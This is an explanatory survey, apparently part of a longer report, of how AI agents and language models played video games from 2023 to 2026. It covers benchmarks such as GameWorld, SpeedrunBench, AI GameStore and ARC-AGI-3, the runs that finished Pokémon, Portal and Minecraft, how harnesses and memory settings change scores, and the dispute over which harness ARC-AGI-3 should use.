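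Script2Play averaged 0.640 on five unfamiliar 3D games, which paused between moves. The general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.473. GameScaling-9B, the best agent in the comparison trained on human play, scored 0.361 after training on 1,600 hours of recordings. In Doom, Script2Play scored 12.9 and Game-TARS scored 14.5, though neither had trained on the game.

Well-chosen practice can replace a lot of recordings. But Liu and colleagues chose which skills to practise partly based on what public tests require, and picked the five games because they suited the training. Although the agent had not seen the test games, its developers knew what to prepare it for. Chollet proposed keeping test games secret from developers to prevent this.

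The other project, *Game2Player* (2026), offers a cleaner comparison because it tested the same underlying model with and without training. The agent practised on hundreds of adapted browser games, then faced GameWorld, a test with none of the same games. Training raised average progress from 30.0% to 53.1%, and the trained agent fully completed 29.4% of the tasks. Both sets consist of browser games, so this is good evidence of transfer within a broad but familiar family of games.

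### How different were the new games?

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), gives the example of an agent using what it learned about "mining" in one game for "harvesting" in another, and calls this ability fundamental to the broad generalisation seen in people. The example is fair, but mining and harvesting are similar tasks. The games are similar too. ASKA is a Viking survival game, and so is Valheim, which SIMA 2 trained on. The SIMA Team acknowledge that ASKA and Minecraft resemble the training games, since all of them involve exploring, gathering, crafting and fighting. Doom was new to Game-TARS, but its training had included other shooters.

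*GameWAM* (2026) reports a test in which the new game was even closer to the training game. An agent trained on Minecraft succeeded in 71 of 120 attempts (59%) in VoxeLibre, a similar block-based game, with no further training. The agent's developers left out tasks that use menus because the two games' menus differ too much, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming the agent would cope with very different games.

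SIMA 2's most unusual test was The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. The agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It worked out from on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the device, which is a good sign because the mechanic was new. But a person told it what to do at each stage, so it had to follow instructions rather than discover the aim of the game.

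A game can also be new to an agent's game training but familiar to the language model inside it. Gemini was trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) shows how much a game's fame can matter by comparing Pokémon with Tuxemon, a little-known game of the same type. Ten language models tried to improve on an example of fast play. All ten produced at least one faster run in Pokémon, but four never reached the goal in Tuxemon. ASKA, which came out in 2024, is therefore a better test of SIMA 2 than Minecraft is.

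A study that Luo and colleagues summarise gives the most direct evidence of how the distance between games affects what carries over. It compared 120 combinations of model size, amount of data and variety of games. More varied training helped in related games but did little in distant ones. Early in training, agents improved across very different games, apparently because they were learning to use the controls. Later gains were limited to the training games and similar ones. NitroGen's results fit this pattern, since skill at fighting and moving around carried over much better than knowledge of a particular game's rules.

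DeepMind's next test may be harder in this respect. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presents SIMA 2 as the company's general game-playing agent and announces research in the online space games of the studio Fenris Creations. The research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, where agents will have to plan over weeks or months, and later moves to EVE Frontier, where the rules can change.

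## Language models play commercial video games, 2023 to 2026

SIMA 2 and Game-TARS learned to use a game's controls from recordings of people playing. General-purpose language models can play without that training if software, which researchers call a harness, shows them the game and turns their answers into button presses. In 2024 and 2025 these models mostly played badly, often no better than random play. In September and October 2026 they finished Portal and Minecraft. The models had improved a great deal by then, but harnesses differ so much in the help they give that comparing one run with another is rarely fair.

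### One jump in Super Mario Bros.

Suppose a language model is playing Super Mario Bros. A typical harness gets it through one move like this:

1. The harness freezes the game and records what is happening. It may take a screenshot or, as in *Orak* (2025), search the screen for known objects and list the coordinates of each one.
2. It sends this to the model, along with the rules, the controls, the task and a record of the last few moves.
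3. The model writes out its reasoning. Say Mario is at position 100 and a goomba is at 150, walking towards him. The model notes that walking on would be fatal and that a jump to the right would carry Mario over the goomba.
4. The model answers "jump right", and the harness holds down the matching keys for a fraction of a second.
5. The harness freezes the game again, adds the move to its record and captures the new position.

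At each move, the model's only information about earlier moves is the record the harness sends it. It can correct for a jump that was too short only if the record shows that the jump fell short. In a long game, the record eventually becomes too long to send, so the model has to summarise it or keep notes in files.

The Mario score in *Orak* is the percentage of the distance to the flag that Mario covers before he dies. If he starts at position 40, the flag is at 3,160 and he dies at 820, the score is 100 × (820 − 40) / (3,160 − 40) = 25. The harness also gives the model the size of each kind of object and safety advice about each action, so the model doesn't have to see anything or discover how jumping works. A model that gets only a screenshot has a much harder task, even in the same level. ARC-AGI-3, a test made of new games, later led to a dispute over how much help a harness may give.

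### The tests of 2024 and 2025

The 2024 benchmark BALROG has six games, from simple grid puzzles to NetHack, an enormous dungeon game. The best models made roughly a third of the possible progress overall and almost none in NetHack. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *GameWorld* that models played worse when given images as well as text.

VideoGameBench, from 2025, tests language models on 23 commercial games, which they play from the screen with little help. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. It completed 1.6% of a version that pauses the game while the model produces its next action.

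*lmgame-Bench* (2025) measured how much the harness contributes. Its makers ran 13 models on six games, including Super Mario Bros., Tetris and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, with and without help. The help consisted of a text description of the screen, a record of recent moves, and lessons that the model wrote down after mistakes. Without it, 40% of the runs failed to beat random play, and most models often scored nothing at all in Ace Attorney and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With it, 86.7% of the runs beat random play. The top two models were OpenAI's o3 and o1. (The makers also trained models on some of the games to see whether the skill carried over to other tasks.)

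The harness produced a statistically significant increase in scores on the other five games, but not on Super Mario Bros., where the score was the distance Mario travelled and varied a lot from run to run. The text descriptions of Mario's surroundings came from o3, so the other models relied partly on o3's reading of the screen. In Sokoban and Tetris, the descriptions came straight from the game's internal data, so they contained no errors from misreading the screen. That may be why the harness helped more in those games, although Mario also requires timing, which no description supplies.

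These scores are now mainly of historical interest because far stronger models have replaced the ones tested. The effect of the harness is still relevant. If a text description can raise a model from random play to a respectable score, the low score was mostly due to poor visual perception. The higher score then doesn't measure the ability to interpret the screen, which human players have to do for themselves.

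### Pokémon

The Pokémon games became a popular test in 2025. In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player explores a large world, trains a team of creatures and has to beat eight gym leaders to earn their badges. Battles are turn-based, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly, but finishing the game takes many hours and the player has to remember where to go next.

Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet screenshots, a simple memory for notes, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around the screen, and the model won three badges. Gemini 2.5 Pro later cleared the game in two attempts. The second took 406.5 hours, a time that *SpeedrunBench* also cites. The first took about twice as long, and Joel Zhang, the independent developer who ran it, kept changing the harness during the run.

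Gemini had much more help than Claude. Its harness read information such as the player's location from the game's memory and kept a map of the places the model had explored. The model could also call separate copies of itself, with their own instructions, to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. Finishing the game was still an achievement for the combined system, because a map and a route-finder aren't enough to determine what to do next. But the runs can't show how much better Gemini was than Claude, because their harnesses also differed.

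### Progress without finishing

Ouyang and colleagues tried to remove this problem by giving every model a similar harness. GameWorld, which they released in April 2026, has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris, a Mario-style platformer and a Minecraft clone. The model receives a screenshot and chooses one action, and the game pauses while it chooses. Some models control the mouse and keyboard directly, while others choose from named actions such as "jump", which the software converts into fixed key presses.

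Each task has a target, and the software reads the result from the game's internal data. It records whether the agent reached the target and, if not, how far it got:

progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

An agent that dies can restart until it has used its 100 actions, and only its best attempt counts. If the task is to collect 20 coins and the best attempt ends with 12, the agent's progress is 60%, but the task counts as a failure.

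| Player | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Novice human | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 40.6% |
| Seed-1.8, mouse and keyboard | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, named actions | 12.4% | 30.6% |

The models often got part of the way and then failed. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 55% progress in both running games and puzzles, but only 21% in simulations, such as managing a shop, where the player must track several aims at once.

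The ranking of the best models means little. When Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole test ten times with two of the weaker models, average progress typically varied by about a point, so Gemini's lead of 1.3 points over GPT-5.2 could be chance. The gap between the models and the human players is far too large to be chance, but only two people took part, both postgraduate students in computer science. The limit of 100 key presses or clicks also does not suit people who normally play by tapping keys quickly, and even the expert failed almost a quarter of the tasks.

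The limit of 100 actions also keeps the tasks short, usually to 50 seconds of play or less, because each action usually lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. GameWorld therefore tests whether a model can play many games competently for a short time, and is a poor guide to whether it could finish a long one. Even Game2Player, which had practised on other browser games, made less progress than the novice.

### Playing fast

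Once several models can finish a game, completion no longer distinguishes them, so *SpeedrunBench* measures how quickly they finish, in frames of game time, across nine games. People already compete to finish games as fast as possible, which is called speedrunning, so the models can be compared with human records.

In one test, the models played Pokémon from screenshots until they won the first badge:

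| Player | Frames | Game time at 60 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

All three models would get full marks for completion, but Grok took three times as long as Claude. A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck early. The record is a demanding standard, since speedrunners practise a route many times and most players would take far longer than 11 minutes.

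In the other tests, the model writes a complete list of button presses, the software replays it, and the model learns whether the character reached the goal and in how many frames. The model then edits the list and tries again, usually 200 times. On the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario Bros., DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a run of 1,918 frames when it started from nothing. When it started from a slow but successful run of 9,498 frames, it kept making small changes to that route instead of looking for a better one, and only got down to 9,428 frames.

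This changed when the model could test up to 200 lists before submitting each edit. Starting from the same slow run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record on a level of Super Mario Land, after 220,000 trial runs and about 114 hours. With that many trials, the method resembles a planning agent with a perfect forward model, which made Robin Baumgarten's Mario agent so strong in 2009. These results are good evidence that language models can improve a plan with plenty of feedback, but weak evidence about how they play a game they can't replay. *SpeedrunBench* reports results with the extra trials only for these two short levels. Without the extra trials, the best model took more than twice as long as the record holders, averaged over the games.

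### Portal in a day

On September 5, 2026, an AI enthusiast using the name CozyBlaze announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed Portal, a first-person puzzle game. The player shoots pairs of linked openings onto walls, floors and ceilings, and has to walk or fall through them to cross each room. This often requires a chain of steps in three-dimensional space, which earlier models had been especially bad at.

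Portal stayed paused while GPT-6 Astra chose its next inputs. The model received screenshots and its character's position, and sent back a sequence of inputs. The harness then resumed the game, carried out the sequence and paused again. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the run took 3,336 calls to the software and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's normal prices. With the pauses cut out, the video lasts about two hours. Over the 24-hour run, each call therefore averaged about two seconds of play and 24 seconds with the game paused.

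CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark. It was a single run, and Portal came out in 2007, so many solutions to its rooms are online. But the harness seems to have given the model little beyond its position and the pauses, which makes the result more impressive than the previous year's Pokémon runs. Astra had to turn whatever it knew about a puzzle into exact movements in a 3D room.

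### Four agents and a dragon

Language models have played Minecraft by writing programs since 2023, when a system called Voyager built up its own library of programs. Voyager and its successors mostly aimed at goals such as making diamond tools, which come well before the end of the game. Finishing Minecraft means killing the Ender Dragon, which requires a long series of steps across three worlds.

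Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four copies of Google DeepMind's model beat the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents never saw the screen. They played by writing short JavaScript programs, 2,783 in all, for tasks such as walking somewhere and mining all the iron nearby. After each program, the agent that wrote it got back a text report of its position, health and possessions, or of the error that had stopped the program. An existing library, Mineflayer, carried out basic actions and found routes around obstacles, but the agents had to decide what to do and in what order. They were given only one paragraph of instructions about the game, which contained no strategy.

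They divided the work through the game's chat. Within two hours they had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, the game's second world. There they had to collect ingredients for twelve Eyes of Ender, which locate and open the way to the dragon. Bringing back enough of one ingredient, blaze powder, took more than six hours, partly because one agent burned to death while carrying it.

A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the stronghold that contains the final portal, so each throw gives a line on the map. One agent threw an eye from the point (17.5, −164.5), and it flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The stronghold therefore had to lie somewhere on

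(17.5 + 0.324t, −164.5 − 0.946t)

where t is the distance from the throw in metres. The agent threw a second eye from another place and calculated where the two lines cross. This gave t ≈ 1,280, at about (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), only 43 metres away.

The last stage took nearly 14 hours, about half the run. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health, but no agent pointed this out until about 21 hours into the run. The agents then climbed stacks of dirt to reach the crystals, spent over four and a half hours destroying them, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. By then they had died 605 times in total, and 22% of their programs had ended in an error. The run cost about $520 at list prices.

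The agents also caught some of each other's mistakes. One agent burned to death and a second later reported that it was returning with twelve blaze powder. Another noticed the contradiction within three minutes. Such checking matters on a task with thousands of steps, because a false report can send the whole team to the wrong place.

Two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon, but with more help. In one, Claude Opus 5 had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used a known map and a setting without ordinary monsters. Faldor and colleagues gave their agents no such tools and used a random map, although they chose the Easy setting, in which monsters do less damage. Mineflayer also helped the agents a lot, because it reports blocks hidden behind solid rock and let them read the dragon's internal state, which no human player sees.

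Human players typically take 45 hours to finish the game, so four agents taking 27 hours were neither clearly faster nor clearly slower. This was a single run, so nobody knows how often the same team would succeed. Other systems have had trouble with the game. In a 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system, but turned to farming potatoes after a monster blew it up (Tom's Hardware, *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*).

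### Does pausing make the games too easy?

Many video games are hard mainly because the player has to act in time. A harness that pauses the game removes that demand, so critics can fairly say that the model is playing a different game.

Ouyang and colleagues pause the games in GameWorld while a model chooses its next move. Without the pause, a model that takes two seconds to answer may find that Mario has already fallen off the platform, and its score would reflect the speed of the computers running the model as much as the quality of the decision. Pausing therefore makes sense when the aim is to compare decisions. They also offer a version without pauses, which measures speed as well.

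Pausing the game makes up for slow computers, but it also lets the model study a frozen scene and plan an exact sequence of inputs, which a person playing live can't do. A fair comparison with humans would let them pause the game too.

A model can fail at a game even when it has time to think. On VideoGameBench in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed almost nothing, whether or not the game paused while it chose its moves. But Ouyang and colleagues call real-time play a distinct challenge because it ties the quality of a model's reasoning more closely to its speed and the timing of its actions. KradleBench, published in November 2026, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but a human expert still won at combat.

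The four big runs treated time quite differently:

| Run | What the model received | How it acted | Did the game wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, Gemini 2.5 Pro | screenshots, game data, a map | buttons and a route-finder | mostly, since battles are turn-based |
| GameWorld | screenshots and recent moves | one action at a time | yes |
| Portal, GPT-6 Astra | screenshots and its position | short sequences of inputs | yes |
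| Minecraft, Gemini 4 Argon | text reports | programs | no |

The Minecraft figures confirm that the game kept running. A day in Minecraft lasts 20 minutes, and the run covered about 81 of them, or 27 hours. The agents coped because their programs could react while they were thinking. One background program, for example, kept a character afloat whenever it fell into water. This answers the objection, since the agents wrote these programs themselves, but only where the harness lets a model act through code, and a model using a keyboard and mouse would still have to be fast.

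### Walkthroughs in the training data

Portal, Pokémon and Minecraft are among the most thoroughly documented games. A language model has probably been trained on many guides to each, so it may be following their instructions where a new player would have to work things out.

*lmgame-Bench* tested whether models were relying on memory of the games. It shuffled images from the first level of Super Mario Bros. and asked models to put them in order. Only a few did moderately well, and those were not consistently the better players. The result was more worrying in Ace Attorney, where models whose answers closely resembled transcripts published by fans also tended to score higher. The link disappeared when *lmgame-Bench* hid the characters' names, reworded the text and required the models to reason. Memory had therefore probably helped in Ace Attorney, which is made of text, but knowing what comes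 next in Mario is little use if the player mistimes the jump.

*SpeedrunBench* compares Pokémon with the little-known Tuxemon and finds mixed evidence that a game's fame helps models play it. Some models failed only in Tuxemon, which suggests that fame helps. However, no model improved on the Pokémon example by more than 1%, while GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.6 beat the Tuxemon example by 6.9% and 5.9%. The two examples came from different runs, and one may have been easier to improve on than the other. The comparison is a good idea, but one pair of games is not enough to separate the effect of fame from that of difficulty.

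Knowledge of a game can also mislead a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused different versions of Pokémon and expected to need tea where the version it was playing required a soft drink.

In the Minecraft run, the agents relied on what they already knew. They built low shelters that a tall monster can't enter, and jumped to their deaths to get home quickly, as experienced players do. They also had a web search tool. Their programs and chat show no sign that they used it for help with the game, but a model trained on the guides would hardly need to look them up. Faldor and colleagues say their run doesn't test whether the model could play a game it has never seen.

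Any guide to Minecraft explains that the crystals heal the dragon, but the agents fought it for more than seven hours before one of them pointed this out. They knew the route, but they still had to follow it, notice what had gone wrong and recover from hundreds of deaths. The run is therefore still evidence that a team of agents can pursue a familiar goal for more than a day. Because guides to the game already exist, however, it does not show that these models can learn an unfamiliar one. To test that, designers would have to make a game that nobody has written about.

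## Newly made games as a test of general intelligence, 2025 to 2026

Two tests from early 2026 use games that no guide covers. AI GameStore consists of new, short versions of popular phone and computer games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games that designers invented for the test, and gives players no instructions. The best models of the time did badly on both. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning. With the plainer harness the organisers use to compare companies, it scored 70.3%.

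### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

In 2019, François Chollet gave the main argument for testing on new games. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, as distinct from its skill at a particular task. A score on a familiar game measures only skill, which developers can produce by giving a system enough practice or by building in their own knowledge. Agent57, for example, needed about 41 years of continuous play to pass the human reference score on Skiing. A person who reached the same score in an afternoon would be equally skilled but would have learned far more efficiently. Legg and Hutter's formula would rate the two equally on that game, since it counts only the rewards a player collects.

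Testers can measure how efficiently an agent learns only if they track its learning from the start. If the agent has already practised on the game, or on thousands of similar ones, the testers miss most of that learning.

Chollet's first test, ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1), used puzzles rather than games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Four years later the best score was 53.5%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

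The Foundation believes that recent models did well on both versions partly because they had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which a computer can easily generate and check. The puzzles store colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched green to 3 and magenta to 6 in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

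### A hundred games from the app charts

AI GameStore aims to stay ahead of such training by making games quickly. It sampled about 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then picked out the 100 that suited a short, automatically scored test and needed no special knowledge, such as how to play poker.

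For each of these games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version in JavaScript from a description and corrected it until it passed automatic checks. A researcher then played the game and told the model what to fix, usually in about five rounds. The process took about half an hour per game. The researchers published ten of the games and kept the other 90 private.

*AI GameStore* compares 106 people with seven vision-language models. Each person played ten games once, for two minutes each. Each model played all 100 games three times, for two minutes of game time per run. The harness paused the game every second and sent the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and moves, and the model's own notes. The model returned five sets of key presses, one for each fifth of the next second.

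A score of 100 on each game equals the median human score. The best model averaged 8.5. The models scored less than 1 on 30–40% of the games and between 10 and 30 on most of the others, but they beat the median human on a handful of easy ones.

The 8.5 is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores on n games. Scores of 100, 100 and 1 give ∛(100 × 100 × 1) ≈ 21.5, whereas their ordinary mean is 67. Using the geometric mean keeps a few very high scores from hiding failures, a common problem with ordinary means on Atari. But a single zero would reduce the average to zero, so every score below 1 counts as 1.

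That minimum has a large effect. Suppose a model scores 27 on 65 games and almost nothing on the other 35, which the minimum raises to 1. Its geometric mean is 27^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 8.5, the same as the best model's. If the minimum were 0.1, the result would be 3.8. The best model's 8.5% could therefore reflect many games that it plays about a quarter as well as a person and many others that it can hardly play, rather than how well it plays a typical game.

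The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, which need little timing, as on other games, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap. Three annotators rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that require a lot of memory, planning, or working out how the game behaves. They came close to the median person almost only on games that depend heavily on a single ability.

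The code is new, but the games closely resemble existing ones. People who compared clips of the adapted games with the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games. Many of the games would be familiar to anyone who plays phone games. The models also got a description, so they had less to discover. *AI GameStore* is therefore best suited to testing how quickly a player can pick up a new version of a familiar kind of game. All seven models date from 2025 and have been replaced by far stronger ones, so the 8.5% figure doesn't show what models could do by the end of 2026.

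### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 requires more discovery. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) set up its own game studio to make it and released the full test in March 2026. The test has 135 games: 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models over the internet, and 55 fully private games for an annual contest.

Every game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basic idea. A model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but it gets no rules and no description of what winning looks like. GVGAI-LLM, by contrast, gives models the rules in English.

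In the public game code-named s5i5, coloured mechanisms change length and rotate when the player clicks on certain cells. The player has to find those cells by trial, learn what each one does, and then guess which arrangement would finish the level. GPT-6 Astra recorded the controls in its notes as "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first entry apparently means that clicking on the cell at (39, 4) shortens the mechanism with colour 9. Another note contains a plan to extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to length 2, and then shorten mechanism 8 to length 1.

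The designers tried to make the games so that knowledge of the world or of other games would help little. The games rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green never means "go". The designers also keep the games' informal names secret, because a name might give a hint.

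The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs 400 lines on its own and a single 400-line program can solve both, the games have too much in common. The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. The first levels are easier to pass by luck, and on one of them a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of success.

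The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. These differences are meant to prevent programs that work only on the public games from scoring well. ARC Prize showed that such programs are possible by releasing one that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games.

### The human standard

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people can solve each game, though not necessarily everyone. It tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level without having seen the game before, and many of the games were solved by six or more.

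The average person scores far below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

ARC Prize ranks the people who finished each level by the number of actions they used, and sets the standard at the middle person's count, or the higher count of the middle two. People who gave up are excluded, so an agent that scores 100% has done considerably better than a typical visitor to the test centre.

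### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions. Chollet's idea could also cover time, computing power or risk, but a count of actions allows a direct comparison between people and programs. If the human standard for a level is h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where the human standard is 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions, so an agent that takes twice as many as the human standard scores 25% instead of 50%. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores zero.

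A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more because they require more understanding. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a game with five levels, weighted from 1 to 5. The total score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

| Agent | Levels finished | Actions per level | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first four | same as the human standard | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 66.7% |
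| B | all five | twice the human standard | 25% |

Agent A's score is far higher than agent B's, even though only B solved the whole game, because the score defines intelligence as efficiency. An agent that eventually works everything out can therefore score low, so it also helps to know how many levels each agent finished.

The limit of 1.15 prevents one shortcut from dominating the average. The text of the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* limits each level's score to 115%, but the formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%. Suppose an agent reaches the limit on the first four levels and needs 25 actions on the fifth, where the human standard is 20. The fifth level earns (20/25)² = 64%. The game's score would be 98% under the text's limit and about 110% under the formula, which a separate cap cuts to 100%. Under either limit, speed on some levels can make up for slowness on others, so a score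 of 100% doesn't prove that the agent matched people on every level.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a run when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because such a level could earn no more than 4%. But stopping the run also prevents the agent from playing any later levels. ARC Prize has since observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. An agent that would have understood the game late could therefore lose much more than 4%.

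The count also excludes any reasoning a model does before it acts in the real game, and any moves it tests in a simulator it has written itself. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needed, but not how much computation. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

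### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize held a trial contest in July and August 2025 with three public and three hidden games. StochasticGoose, by the company Tufa Labs, won with 12.58%. It trained a neural network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, so it wasted fewer moves on actions that did nothing. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% by mapping the screens it had reached and the actions that linked them. Both tried a great many actions to find a winning combination.

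Language models started even lower on the full test. In March 2026 the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The table shows scores on the semi-private games. Scores for the October and November models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the rest come from ARC Prize. In September, ARC Prize began reporting scores with the provider adapter, which preserves more of the model's memory.

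| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but the model's lower standard score implies that it used the adapter.

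The same list shows that skill at the older puzzles does not guarantee skill at the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. One reason may be that the games require exploring and remembering what has happened. Another may be that the models had trained on more puzzles of the older kind.

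Claude Opus 5 was the first model to make substantial progress. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no earlier model had finished. It also wrote some games as algebra and worked out equations for reflections without prompting, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

In a run with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. For the strongest models, ARC Prize was wrong to expect that people would still be more efficient than AI after programs learned to finish the games. It had thought programs would need much more exploration.

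### What each harness lets the model remember

Both harnesses present the same games, and neither explains the rules. They differ in what the model still has when it chooses its next move. The standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write in its replies, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, and when the conversation gets long it replaces the older part with a summary. (AI companies call this summarising "compaction".)

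Suppose a model clicks on a blue block and a wall disappears. It infers that blue blocks are switches and that the next one probably opens the passage on the right. The standard harness keeps an inference only if the model includes it in its reply, for example by writing "blue = switch". Otherwise, on the next move the model can see what it did but has to work out the meaning again. With the adapter, the model keeps the inference either way.

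When Bigio and Sanders examined GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in July, they also found that the official harness dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, at about one character each, so the history could hold about 42 screens. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

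In a rerun of the public games that kept the model's reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI argued that the official scores had measured the harness as well as the model. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already retain reasoning and summarise long conversations, so a test without these features doesn't show how the model performs in normal use.

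ARC Prize replied that it uses a common approach, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also holds that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. This reflects a worry that people will build their own understanding of the games into the harness and credit it to the model.

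ARC Prize had good evidence for that worry. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so scores achieved with it are a poor measure of general ability.

But that result is a weak argument against the provider adapter, which contains nothing about these games and uses features that the company offers for any long task. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% also came on semi-private games, so the benefit was not limited to a few examples that somebody had studied. The adapter is the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because the human testers, too, could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

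The standard harness is still useful for the narrower question of how well models manage when they have to keep their own notes. But it is not fully neutral, because a model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more under it than one that habitually writes things down. The Decoder also asks whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's had. If so, the gap between 7.8% and 30.2% in July partly reflects the interface. The choice of harness can change the order of the models. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and loses by about 2 with the adapter.

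GPT-6 Astra's scores at different settings for reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it answers, show how much the memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

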